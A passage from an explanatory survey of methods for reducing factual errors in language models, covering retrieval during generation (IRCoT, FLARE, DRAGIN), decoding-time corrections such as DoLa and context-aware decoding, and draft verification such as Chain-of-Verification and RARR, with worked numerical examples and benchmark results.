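Real outcomes are probably not independent, since a poorly documented film is likely to have a poorly documented director. But even then, a single search could not find both passages more than 30% of the time, because that is how often it finds the second one. The two-search figure assumes that the model reads the first passage correctly. If it takes the wrong name one time in ten, 64% drops to about 58%. Longer chains fail more often, and four linked searches that each succeed 80% of the time would find everything only 41% of the time.

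Trivedi and colleagues built a method, IRCoT, that links searches in this way. It relies on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and works as follows:

1. Search with the user's question and collect a few paragraphs.
2. Have the model write one sentence of reasoning from the question, the collected paragraphs and its earlier reasoning.
3. Use that sentence as the next query and add the results to the collection.
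4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model states an answer or reaches eight steps.
5. Give the collected paragraphs, at most 15, to a model that answers the question afresh.

In the running example, the first search finds the film page and the model writes "The director of *Northern Quay* is Ana Ruiz", which becomes the second query. On four sets of multi-step questions, with GPT-3 writing the reasoning, IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search. Both methods could collect up to 15 paragraphs, so IRCoT's advantage did not come from collecting more text.

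### Searching when the model is unsure

IRCoT searches after every sentence of reasoning, whether or not the model needs help. This costs time and may bring in distracting text. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed searching only when the model seems unsure of what it is about to say. Their method, FLARE, starts with an ordinary search and then repeats these steps:

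1. The model drafts the next sentence without looking at any retrieved text.
2. The program checks the probability of each token in the draft. If none falls below a chosen threshold, it keeps the sentence and moves on.
3. Otherwise, it turns the draft into a query. It either deletes the low-probability tokens or asks a model to write a question about each doubtful phrase.
4. It searches, replaces the old passages in the prompt with the new ones, and has the model write the sentence again.

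Suppose the draft reads "Ana Ruiz was born in Madrid", and "Madrid" has a probability of 70.5%, as in the softmax example at the start. That is below a threshold of 80%, so the program searches for "Ana Ruiz was born in" or "In which city was Ana Ruiz born?" If the search finds the passage about Ruiz, the model can replace "Madrid" with "Cadiz".

Removing the doubtful word from the query helps, because otherwise the search may favour pages that connect Ruiz with Madrid. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a draft that says Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, when he attended the University of Delaware. A search for the full sentence could return pages about the wrong university. They also found that using the drafted sentence as the query, rather than the sentence before it, raised exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA by about 10 points. This makes sense, since the previous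 sentence may name Ruiz but does not mention her birthplace.

FLARE treats every token alike, so an uncertain "the" can trigger a search just as an uncertain city can. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to separate the two. Their method gives each token a score,

S = H × a × s,

and searches when the score exceeds a threshold. H is the entropy of the model's probabilities at that position, −Σ p log p, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. The second factor, a, is based on attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the model's computation at a later one. It is the largest weight that any later token places on this one, so tokens that affect the rest of the answer score higher. The last factor, s, is 0 for common function words such as "the" and "in", and 1 for everything else.

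With probabilities of 70.5% for Madrid, 26% for Cadiz and 3.5% for Seville, the entropy is about 0.71 using natural logarithms. If a later token places a weight of 0.9 on the city, the score is 0.71 × 0.9 × 1, or about 0.64. This score would trigger a search if the threshold were 0.6.

DRAGIN also uses attention to write the query. It takes the earlier tokens that most influenced the doubtful one and puts them in their original order, producing a query such as "Northern Quay director Ana Ruiz born". This query can include words from much earlier in the text, unlike one made from the latest sentence. DRAGIN then cuts off the answer just before "Madrid", adds three retrieved passages to the prompt and lets the model continue. In a test using the same trigger for both methods, these queries worked better than FLARE's.

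DRAGIN needs access to attention weights, so it cannot run on commercial services that hide them. *IntrAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for finding information in scientific papers, still uses it as the baseline for retrieval during generation.

Both methods search partway through an answer. Huang notes that waiting for a complete draft would give the search more context but also more unsupported assumptions.

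### Confident errors

The main objection to FLARE and DRAGIN is that token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a model's answer is correct. If the model gives the wrong answer "Madrid" a probability of 95%, FLARE with a threshold of 80% will accept the sentence without searching. Readers are least likely to notice such errors, because the wording gives no sign of doubt.

Jiang and colleagues justify their trigger by arguing that large models tend to be well calibrated, which means that statements given a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time. But even with perfect calibration, the trigger misses many errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, 800 of them with 95% confidence and 200 with 60%. If it is perfectly calibrated, 40 of the more confident claims and 80 of the others are wrong. With a threshold of 80%, the system searches for evidence only on the 200 less confident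 claims, so it can correct at most 80 of the 120 errors.

Token probabilities also mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. A model that is certain of Cadiz may still split its probability between "Cadiz", "the port of Cadiz" and "southern Spain". A token can also have a high probability when the fact is in doubt. If the tokeniser splits "Madrid" into "Mad" and "rid", the second piece will have a probability close to 100% once the first is in place, whatever the truth about Ruiz, so only the first piece's probability can reveal any doubt.

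Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 35 ways of deciding when to retrieve, all with Llama 3.1 8B, by checking whether each signal predicted if the model could answer the question correctly without retrieval. Most of the published retrieval systems did little better than chance. DRAGIN was among the weak ones, even though its final answers were often among the best. Nearly all of these systems leaned heavily towards either overconfidence, predicting that the model would be right when it was wrong, or the reverse.

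This test used only one fairly small model, and larger ones may be better calibrated. It also measured whether the model could answer the whole question, whereas FLARE and DRAGIN check for doubt about a single word. But other results support the same conclusion. Su and colleagues compared several methods using the same way of writing queries and varied only when they searched. FLARE's trigger did worse than searching after every sentence, and DRAGIN's did better than both. However, in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, IRCoT, which doesn't measure doubt, was about as accurate as DRAGIN on the three multi-hop datasets.

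If a system can perform that well without detecting when the model is uncertain, much of the benefit of these methods probably comes from better queries. The case for naming Ana Ruiz in the second search is therefore stronger than the case for waiting to search until the model is uncertain.

A higher threshold would catch more of the confident errors, but it also makes FLARE search more often. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some reasoning, Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell once more than half of the sentences triggered a search. They suspect that unnecessary passages disrupted answers that were already right.

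Other signals may work better than raw token probabilities. One is whether the model's answers differ when it is asked the same question several times. If they do, the system searches. In the 35-method comparison, simple measures of this kind and the average entropy of an answer predicted what the model knew better than most of the elaborate systems did. But Huang cautions that agreement between samples from one model is not independent evidence. If the model has firmly learned that Ruiz comes from Madrid, it will answer Madrid every time and the system will not search.

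## The case for correcting the model while it generates

Retrieval gives a model more text to work from, but supporters of decoding-time correction argue that the right answer is often already in the prompt or the model's weights, and the model still generates the wrong token. In the softmax example, Cadiz's logit was only one below Madrid's. A model in that position could answer correctly without retrieval if a correction during decoding made Cadiz score higher than Madrid.

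Models sometimes overlook text in their prompts. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave a model from Meta's LLaMA family a document that listed Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022. When they asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, the model answered "Two". They attribute the error partly to training data that predates the 2022 win.

These methods are appealing partly because most need no document collection and some add only a few per cent to the running time. But they require access to the model's logits or internal activations, so only the provider can apply them to a commercial service that returns just text.

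### Comparing two predictions

Many of these methods compute two predictions for the next token and favour tokens that do better in one than in the other. Huang gives a general score for a token w:

s(w) = a · log p₊(w) − b · log p₋(w).

Here p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is a reference prediction, usually from a weaker or less informed source, and a and b are their weights. The program applies the softmax to the resulting scores instead of the original logits.

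The idea goes back to *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), in which Li, Holtzman and colleagues tried to make text more coherent rather than more accurate. They took p₊ from a large model and p₋ from a small one, because faults such as repetition are more common in small models. With a and b both set to 1, the score is log(p₊/p₋).

Used alone, this ratio gives absurd results. In one of their examples, sensible continuations included "1961" and "Hawaii", but the token with the highest ratio was "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of 3 in a billion and the small model 8 in 100 trillion, so the ratio was about 37,500. The ratio can also be too low for a correct token when both models give it a high probability. The word "unicorn" consists of the tokens "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%. Its ratio is therefore close to 1, lower than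 the ratios of many bad continuations.

Li, Holtzman and colleagues solved both problems by restricting the candidates to plausible tokens. A token stays in the running only if

p₊(w) ≥ c · (the highest p₊ of any token),

and they set c to 0.1. "NetMessage" fails this test by a wide margin. After "unic", only "orn" passes, so it wins whatever its ratio.

The cut-off also limits what a contrast can correct. When c is 0.1 and the top token has a probability above about 91%, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the model always chooses the top token. If the preferred prediction gives Madrid 95%, the contrast cannot change the answer to Cadiz. It therefore cannot correct confident errors, which FLARE's trigger also misses.

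### DoLa: late layers against early ones

The language models discussed here process text through a stack of layers, 32 in the smallest LLaMA model. Each layer adds to a vector, and a final step turns the last layer's vector into logits. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for "decoding by contrasting layers", also applied that final step to earlier layers, which shows what the model would have predicted if it had stopped there.

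Chuang and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. The predictions for words such as "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers, but those for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few. They concluded that the later layers may be adding factual knowledge, and that decoding should favour tokens whose probability rises late.

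For every token it generates, DoLa does the following:

1. It computes predictions from the final layer and from a set of earlier layers.
2. It measures how far each earlier prediction is from the final one, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two predictions p and q with average m, this is ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), which is zero if they are identical.
3. It takes the earlier layer with the largest divergence as the reference.
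4. It discards every token whose final-layer probability is less than a tenth of the highest.
5. It subtracts the reference log-probability of each remaining token from its final log-probability and applies the softmax.

The softmax example can serve as the final layer. Suppose that the chosen early layer gives Madrid 70%, Cadiz 10% and Seville 1%, with the rest spread over other words:

| | Madrid | Cadiz | Seville |
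|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 70% | 10% | 1% |
| Final layer | 70.5% | 26% | 3.5% |
| Final divided by early | 1.01 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| DoLa's prediction | 28% | 72% | 0% |

Madrid's probability barely changes between the layers, while Cadiz's more than doubles, so DoLa chooses Cadiz. Seville has the highest ratio of the three and would have been chosen without the cut-off, which removes it because 3.5% is less than a tenth of 70.5%.

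DoLa does not check which city is correct. If the early layer had given Cadiz the higher probability and the later layers had raised the probability of Madrid, DoLa would have strengthened Madrid. Huang notes that the probability of a wrong answer can grow from layer to layer, just as that of a right one can. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct misinformation the model learned in training.

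DoLa also needs some tuning. Its experiments divided each model's layers into two to four groups and mostly used validation questions to choose the group that supplies the reference. The upper layers worked best for TruthfulQA's short answers and the lower ones for reasoning and longer text. Choosing the reference layer at random did worse than ordinary decoding. Once set up, DoLa increased the time per token by only 1% to 8%.

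### More right answers and more wrong ones

The best-known evidence for DoLa comes from TruthfulQA and the original LLaMA models of 2023. Those models are long out of date, but the results still show how easily a single score can mislead. For LLaMA-33B, Chuang and colleagues compared ordinary decoding with DoLa and with the older contrast between a large and a small model, here LLaMA-7B:

| | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | Contrast with small model |
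|---|---|---|---|
| True | 62.5% | 56.4% | 81.5% |
| Informative | 69.0% | 92.4% | 45.0% |
| Both true and informative | 31.7% | 49.1% | 36.7% |
| "I have no comment" | 38.1% | 8.2% | 62.7% |

On TruthfulQA, DoLa increased the share of answers that were both true and informative by 17.4 points but reduced the share of true answers by 6.1 points. Both happened because the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as true but uninformative, and ordinary decoding gave that reply to more than a third of the questions. DoLa mostly stopped the model from declining to answer, which produced many more useful answers but also raised the share of false answers from 37.5% to 43.6%.

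DoLa therefore made this model worse for anyone who wants as few false statements as possible, but probably better for someone who wants answers. If every "I have no comment" counted as true, the share of false answers among the questions the model answered fell from about 61% to 47% with DoLa. Some of that fall may come from questions that the model had declined but could already have answered correctly, so the fall doesn't measure how many errors DoLa repaired.

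In one example, ordinary decoding dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to 4 July 1776, and DoLa corrected this to 2 August. But in another, DoLa replaced a refusal to say what effects red shoes have with the claim that they make it harder to hide.

DoLa improved truth scores for three of the four LLaMA sizes that Chuang and colleagues tested, but not for LLaMA-33B, although they describe the improvement as consistent. The LLaMA-7B result is cleaner evidence because that model rarely declined to answer. Its truth score rose from 30.4% to 42.1% while its refusal rate fell only from 2.9% to 0.6%, so most of the gain must have come from better answers.

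Contrasting two predictions strengthens whatever differs between them, which need not be factual knowledge. The last column of the table illustrates this problem. The prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the large model followed instructions better than the small one. Subtracting the small model's prediction would then have amplified the refusal.

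### Context-aware decoding: with and without the document

Context-aware decoding, or CAD, is the method that Shi and colleagues proposed for cases like the Argentina question. It keeps the model the same and varies the prompt. For each token, the program runs the model once with the document and once without it, and computes

score = (1 + α) · log p(with) − α · log p(without).

This is the general score with a = 1 + α and b = α. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the document more influence. Shi and colleagues set α to 0.5 for summaries, where CAD also improved the scores, and to 1 for questions where the document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

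Suppose a search has found the passage that gives Ana Ruiz's birthplace, but the model still leans towards Madrid. With α = 1, the softmax makes each probability proportional to p(with)² / p(without). Treating all other continuations as one token, the calculation is:

| | Cadiz | Madrid | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the document | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| With the document | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
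| p(with)² / p(without) | 3.20 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Corrected probability | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Madrid is still the most likely answer when the model is given the document. But the document made Cadiz eight times as likely as before and made Madrid less likely, and CAD amplifies that change. A much weaker correction would also have worked here. Cadiz becomes more likely than Madrid at any α above about 0.09, and its probability is about 70% at α = 0.5.

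If the prompt contains only the page about the film, the model's predictions for the birthplace will be much the same with and without it. The two terms of the formula then reduce to log p, and the answer remains Madrid. CAD can therefore help only if the search has found a passage that contains the right answer.

Unlike DoLa, CAD has no plausibility cut-off. Because the formula gives more weight to the prediction made with the document, a token like "NetMessage" is less likely to be chosen than it would be under a plain ratio, but it still could be. A token whose probability is 0.1% with the document and 0.00001% without it would get a value of 10 in the third row of the table, well ahead of Cadiz.

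Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding (CAD) on Natural Questions, giving each model a document that contained the answer. CAD raised the exact-match score of LLaMA-30B (which Chuang and colleagues call LLaMA-33B) from 23.8% to 34.0%. It slightly lowered the scores of two FLAN-T5 models, which had seen Natural Questions in training and already scored above 80%. In a family of older models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, CAD helped the larger models more when the document conflicted with what they had learned in training. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on this prior knowledge.

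### When the document names the wrong city

CAD would amplify a false document just as strongly. Suppose the model correctly remembers that Ruiz was born in Cadiz, but the document wrongly says Seville. The model gives Cadiz 0.80, Seville 0.05 and everything else 0.15 without the document, and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 with it. These are the same numbers as before with the cities changed, so CAD gives Seville 0.89 and Cadiz 0.09. CAD therefore gets the answer wrong where ordinary decoding would have got it right.

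One of CAD's most impressive results comes from NQ-Swap, a test that rewards this behaviour. It takes documents from Natural Questions, replaces the correct answer in each with a random name of a person, place or other entity, and counts the planted name as correct. CAD raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%. This is a large improvement in faithfulness to the document, but it also means that the model gave the planted false answer about four times as often.

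Following the document is still right when the model is summarising it, or answering from a company handbook that has changed since the model's training ended. For open questions answered from web pages of mixed quality, CAD is limited by the quality of the search that supplies the pages. Some later decoders are designed to weigh the passage against the model's memory instead of always favouring the passage.

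### Shifting the model's activations

Another option is to change the computation before the model produces logits. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) does this in the attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them.

For each head, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that separates true answers from false ones using only that head's output. The training data was drawn from 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Most heads were of little use, but the probe for the best one classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers selected the 48 best heads and, for each, found the direction from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. During generation, the program shifts each selected head's output by a fixed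 amount in that head's direction at every token.

Li, Patel and colleagues report a gap of about 40 percentage points between the probes' accuracy in classifying answers and LLaMA-7B's accuracy in producing them. They take this as a sign that the model has information about what is true even when it writes something false. The gap is probably larger than the share of errors a decoder could repair. A probe only classifies a finished answer as true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time. The model has to produce the answer itself, which is harder than recognising a correct one.

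The intervention raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 43.5%. But putting example questions and answers from the same 5% of TruthfulQA in the prompt achieved 49.5% without changing the activations, and using both methods gave 51.4%. If the intervention is too strong, the model increasingly replies "I have no comment", so this method too can replace errors with non-answers.

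The learned directions carried over to other question sets to a limited extent. On Natural Questions, LLaMA-7B ranked the correct answer above a plausible false one 51.3% of the time, up from 46.6%. On TriviaQA, the figure rose from 89.6% to 91.1%.

### Newer ways to use the layers

Several recent methods try to improve on DoLa. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) keeps DoLa's formula and changes only how the early layer is picked. The choice depends on how each layer distributes its attention over the earlier tokens, rather than on a comparison of predicted words. One version picks the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's, another picks the layer whose attention is most widely spread, and a third picks the layer whose attention is most concentrated.

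They compared three versions of the method with ordinary decoding and DoLa on LLaMA models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the MC2 score measures how much of the probability the model gives to the listed answers goes to the true ones. For LLaMA-7B, choosing the most concentrated attention gave an MC2 of 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa. For Mistral-7B, none of the three versions beat DoLa by more than 0.1 points. MC1, which measures whether the best true answer ranks above every false one, did not improve reliably, and DoLa still had the highest MC1 for four of the six models.

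Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, argue that many errors arise in the deeper layers, which is almost the opposite of DoLa's starting assumption. Their method, DeLask, computes how each layer changes the predicted probabilities. If a layer in the second half of the model largely reverses the previous layer's change, DeLask mixes the two layers' outputs to weaken the reversal.

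Both assumptions could be partly right. The later layers may correct some wrong predictions and make some right ones wrong. A late change would then show that the model's prediction was not yet stable, but would give little information about which answer is true.

With LLaMA3-8B, DeLask beat ordinary decoding on all nine measures that Li, You and colleagues report, by 0.2 to 2 points. They set its threshold by hand, and their main TruthfulQA result uses the threshold that scored highest on TruthfulQA, so it probably overstates the gain somewhat. In their tests on the same model, two older methods did worse than ordinary decoding, DoLa on all nine measures and inference-time intervention on eight.

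Another approach is to build a better reference model to contrast with the answering model. Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*, trained a copy of Llama 2 7B to avoid correct answers and then subtracted its logits from those of the answering model. This method averaged 53.2 across three multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, compared with 40.1 for ordinary decoding with the 7-billion-parameter chat model and 42.2 with the 70-billion-parameter one. It leaves the answering model's weights unchanged but requires training and running a second model.

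### Borrowing scores from reference answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, use a form of retrieval to help choose tokens. Their method, RAD, searches a small store of the model's own logits instead of a document collection. To build the store, they run the model over correct answers to between 10 and 400 reference questions, normally 100. At each position, they save an embedding of the last eight tokens and the model's logits for the next one.

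When the model later answers a new question, RAD embeds the last eight tokens it has written and looks for stored entries with a similarity above a threshold, usually 0.7. It averages their logits, giving closer matches more weight, and adds the result to the model's own:

final logits = model's logits + 0.5 · retrieved logits.

If nothing in the store is similar enough, the model continues as usual.

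In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model was asked when the American hospital categories called MS-DRGs came into effect. Without RAD, it wrote "on October 1, 20" followed by "2", which led to the wrong year, 2023. The "2" had a logit of 33.4, against 32.4 for "0". RAD found a stored fragment, "August 23, 20", after which "0" had by far the higher logit. Adding half of the retrieved logits put "0" ahead by about 55 to 43, and the model wrote 2008. Nguyen and colleagues count this as correct, but the categories took effect on October 1, 2007, the first day of the US government's 2008 fiscal year.

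The fragment matched because it was also a date, though it had nothing to do with hospital categories. It pushed the model towards the first decade of the century, and the model supplied the final "8". The answer was much closer to the truth but still a year late, and the same fragment could just as easily have made a correct answer of 2023 wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the product of the truth and informativeness scores rose by 2.2 to 5 points over ordinary decoding, and on the question set WikiQA by 1 to 2 points. When they answered TruthfulQA with a store built from WikiQA, Gemma-2-9B kept 3.8 points of its 5-point gain, so most of that gain did not depend on references from the same question set. Qwen2.5-7B, however, kept only 0.4 of its 2.3 points.

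RAD changes little when the model is confident. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B, it altered almost no tokens in the most confident half of positions and 37% in the least confident quarter. If the model were confident that Ruiz comes from Madrid, RAD would therefore probably not change that answer.

The comparison included DoLa and CAD, and CAD often did worse than ordinary decoding. This is weak evidence about CAD as Shi and colleagues designed it. The prompts that Nguyen and colleagues list for CAD omit the instruction line, and those for question answering contain no document, so the test appears to have contrasted prompts with and without an instruction.

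### Checking and repairing during generation

All the methods so far adjust the next token and leave earlier ones alone. If the model has already written the wrong director's name, Huang points out, better scores for the following tokens may only produce a fluent sentence about the wrong person. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, let the system go back. Their method works at three levels:

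1. It scores each candidate token as 0.6 times the similarity between the token's internal representation and the average of those already accepted, plus 0.4 times the token's probability. It rejects tokens that score below 0.4.
2. It groups the accepted tokens into segments and scores each one for the quality of its tokens, the smoothness of its transitions and its fit with the input. It keeps segments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For segments in between, it rewrites the weakest token and its neighbours, up to three times.
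3. It assembles segments into complete answers, scores them for consistency and starts again if the result is too low. After two failed rounds, it replies that it cannot answer.

These scores measure how well a token fits the surrounding text, not whether the resulting statement is true. If Madrid and Cadiz both have a similarity of 0.9, with probabilities of 70.5% and 26%, their scores are about 0.82 and 0.64. Both pass the first check, and Madrid still ranks higher.

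Checking whether an answer fits the text is more useful when the prompt contains the answer, as it usually does in the question sets Zhu and colleagues used. One passage reports that the American footballer Frank Gore ran 148 yards in the first half and scored on a 61-yard run. When asked how many yards Gore scored, Token-Guard gave 61, while the other methods gave 148 or stated that the passage didn't contain the answer.

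Averaged over seven tests, Token-Guard raised the token F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.3% to 51.0%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 44.3% to 54.0%. The best comparison method for each model reached 34.7% and 45.8%, respectively. The comparison methods prompted the model to reason step by step or searched among several continuations, and did not include DoLa or CAD.

Part of the gain comes from Token-Guard's prompt, which tells the model to rely on the input and prescribes the form of the answer. In a test on two of the datasets, removing this prompt eliminated nearly half the improvement over the unaided Llama model. Token F1 penalises surplus words, so a more concise answer can score higher without being more accurate. Token-Guard is also slow, taking 113 seconds per answer on average, compared with about 10 for ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. Zhu and colleagues say it cannot compensate for missing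 domain knowledge.

### The missing comparison with retrieval

The table gives typical results for the four main successors. The measures differ, so only figures within a row are comparable:

| Method and model | Measure | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-guided selection, LLaMA-7B | TruthfulQA, MC2 | 40.4 | 56.5 | 62.8 |
| Attention-guided selection, Mistral-7B | TruthfulQA, MC2 | 48.0 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
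| Layer skipping, LLaMA3-8B | TruthfulQA, MC2 | 57.1 | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| RAD, Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA, true × informative | 52.3 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
| RAD, Gemma-2-9B | TruthfulQA, true × informative | 58.3 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| Token-Guard, Llama 3.1 8B | Average token F1 | 28.3 | not tested | 51.0 |
| Token-Guard, Qwen3-8B | Average token F1 | 44.3 | not tested | 54.0 |

(The rows for attention-guided selection use the version that prefers concentrated attention.)

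Neither these four methods nor DHI was compared with naive RAG on the same model. Nguyen and colleagues call RAD an alternative to retrieval-augmented generation, but the closest comparison in their experiments is with a method that adds similar questions and their answers to the prompt. Those examples come from the same 100 references and may not contain the fact needed to answer the new question. The results therefore show that these methods can sometimes outperform ordinary decoding, but not that they can replace retrieval.

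In CAD's test on Natural Questions, the baseline model reads a correct document and decodes in the usual way, as in naive RAG after a perfect search. CAD scored about 10 points higher, which is good evidence that LLaMA-30B was not using all the information in the document. But CAD needed the same document, so the result supports adding CAD to retrieval rather than choosing between them.

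## The case for checking and revising a finished draft

Advocates of draft revision check the answer after the model has finished, because a complete draft shows which claims need evidence. Decoding-time methods have to choose each token before the rest of the answer exists. If a biography of Ana Ruiz makes thirty claims and only her birthplace is wrong, a revision system can search for her birthplace, change one word and leave the rest alone. Draft revision also works on plain text, so anyone can apply it to a commercial service that does not expose its logits.

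The case for revising a draft depends on the check being more reliable than the draft. Chain-of-Verification has the model check its draft from memory, while RARR, RAC and CounterRefine compare the draft with documents.

### Asking about one fact at a time

A model can get a fact wrong in a long answer and still get it right when someone asks about that fact alone. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a list of politicians born in New York that included Hillary Clinton. When the question was simply where Clinton was born, the answer was Chicago, which is correct. Their method uses such questions to check a draft:

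1. The model answers the user's question as usual.
2. It reads its draft and writes questions that test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft to fit the new answers.

In the simplest version, the model writes the check questions and their answers together with the draft in the prompt, so it tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. In the factored version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft. In a third version, factor+revise, it also compares each new answer with the draft and flags contradictions. On biographies by Llama 65B, these three versions raised the FActScore from 55.9% to 60.8%, 63.7% and 71.4% respectively.

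Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions in the factored version, so "Where was Ana Ruiz born?" is a better check than "Was Ana Ruiz born in Madrid?" In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever claim a yes-or-no question contained.

Much of the improvement came from deleting claims. The table shows the average number of right and wrong items per answer, using the best version for each task. The biography figures are estimates from the average score and the average number of facts:

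| | Draft | After verification |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace: right names | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Lists: wrong names | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Biographies: supported facts | about 9.3 | about 8.8 |
| Biographies: unsupported facts | about 7.3 | about 3.5 |

The method is worthwhile for biographies, where it removed half of the unsupported facts but very few supported ones. The lists, however, lost more than a third of their correct names. The method clearly added correct information only on closed-book questions with several short answers, where it raised recall from 38% to 46% and precision from 40% to 50%.

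The verified biographies also had a higher FActScore than those of PerplexityAI, a commercial system with retrieval, which scored 61.6%. But PerplexityAI's biographies contained about 25 supported facts each, nearly three times as many as the verified ones, and were more accurate on very rare facts.

On the list task, about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, while the model answered about 70% of the check questions correctly. That gap is the best evidence that a model can get facts right that its draft gets wrong. However, the check questions were probably easier, since they asked where a named person was born rather than who was born in a given city. If the user's question is already "Where was Ana Ruiz born?", the check question adds nothing. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that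 without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers.

### Whether a model can correct itself

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the right one to begin with. They tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them and trying again, with no outside evidence. GPT-4's score on 100 closed-book HotpotQA questions stayed at 49% after one round of review and fell to 43% after a second. That is a difference of only six questions, but the results on other tests were similar. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89% after two rounds. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round, perhaps because being asked to look for problems pushed it towards another option.

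Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but some used the reference answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-4 reached 59% on the HotpotQA questions. The rule removes the hardest part of the task, which is to avoid changing a right answer to a wrong one, and reference answers are not available in real use. Huang and colleagues also traced some gains to a poor first prompt. On one constrained writing task, a better first prompt produced a score of 81.8% without any revision, compared with 75.1% for a revised draft.

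A more recent comparison has the same flaw. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought reasoning, RAG, the two combined, voting among several answers, and self-verification. Self-verification did best on FEVER, with about 90% accuracy, and on TruthfulQA, with about 80%. But the verification prompt included the correct answer from the dataset, along with the model's own answer and some retrieved documents, so these results are weak evidence that verification beats RAG when the correct answer is unknown.

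Newer models are better at correcting themselves, but how much they improve depends heavily on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five groups of models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The gains were largest on logic puzzles that involve finding values to satisfy a formula, where a second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Checking a solution to such a puzzle is much easier than finding one. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which mix knowledge and reasoning, the gains ranged from 1.2 to 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong answers to 10.6% of those questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on another 9.3%.

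A wrong birthplace is harder to spot than a mistake in a logic puzzle, because nothing in the word "Madrid" shows that it is wrong. Using a stronger model may not help much. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites work by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did, apparently because the errors that remain in strong models are harder to correct.

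The objection is strongest when a model reviews a short answer from memory. Chain-of-Verification partly avoids it by asking the model about each claim separately, without showing it the draft, which can help with long answers. The other three methods avoid it by bringing in outside evidence, although a model still has to judge that evidence correctly.

### A search for every claim

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, wanted to add evidence to a finished text while changing as little of it as possible. Their system used Google's PaLM model for most of the work:

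1. PaLM reads the draft and writes questions about its claims. It does this three times, and the program pools the questions.
2. A Google search for each question returns five web pages, and a ranking model picks the most relevant stretch of up to four sentences.
3. PaLM states the answer that the draft implies and the one that the evidence implies, then judges whether they agree.
4. If they disagree, PaLM finds the words at fault and rewrites them. The program rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the text.
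5. The program attaches up to five pieces of evidence to the revised text.

In one example, the system corrected the name of the songwriter behind "If She Knew What She Wants" from Henry Roth to Jules Shear.

As with FLARE, keeping a doubtful claim out of the query helps. One draft said that California produces the most peaches in the United States. A search with that sentence found an article that supported it, while the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article saying that South Carolina had overtaken California. The agreement check in step 3 also helps. Without it, the system read a general article about ships' ballast water and wrongly said that ballast water had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef.

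Even with the check, irrelevant evidence can lead the system to wrongly change a correct claim. A draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* had aired on NBC. The search found a page advertising the series on MeTV, which showed repeats, and the system replaced NBC with MeTV.

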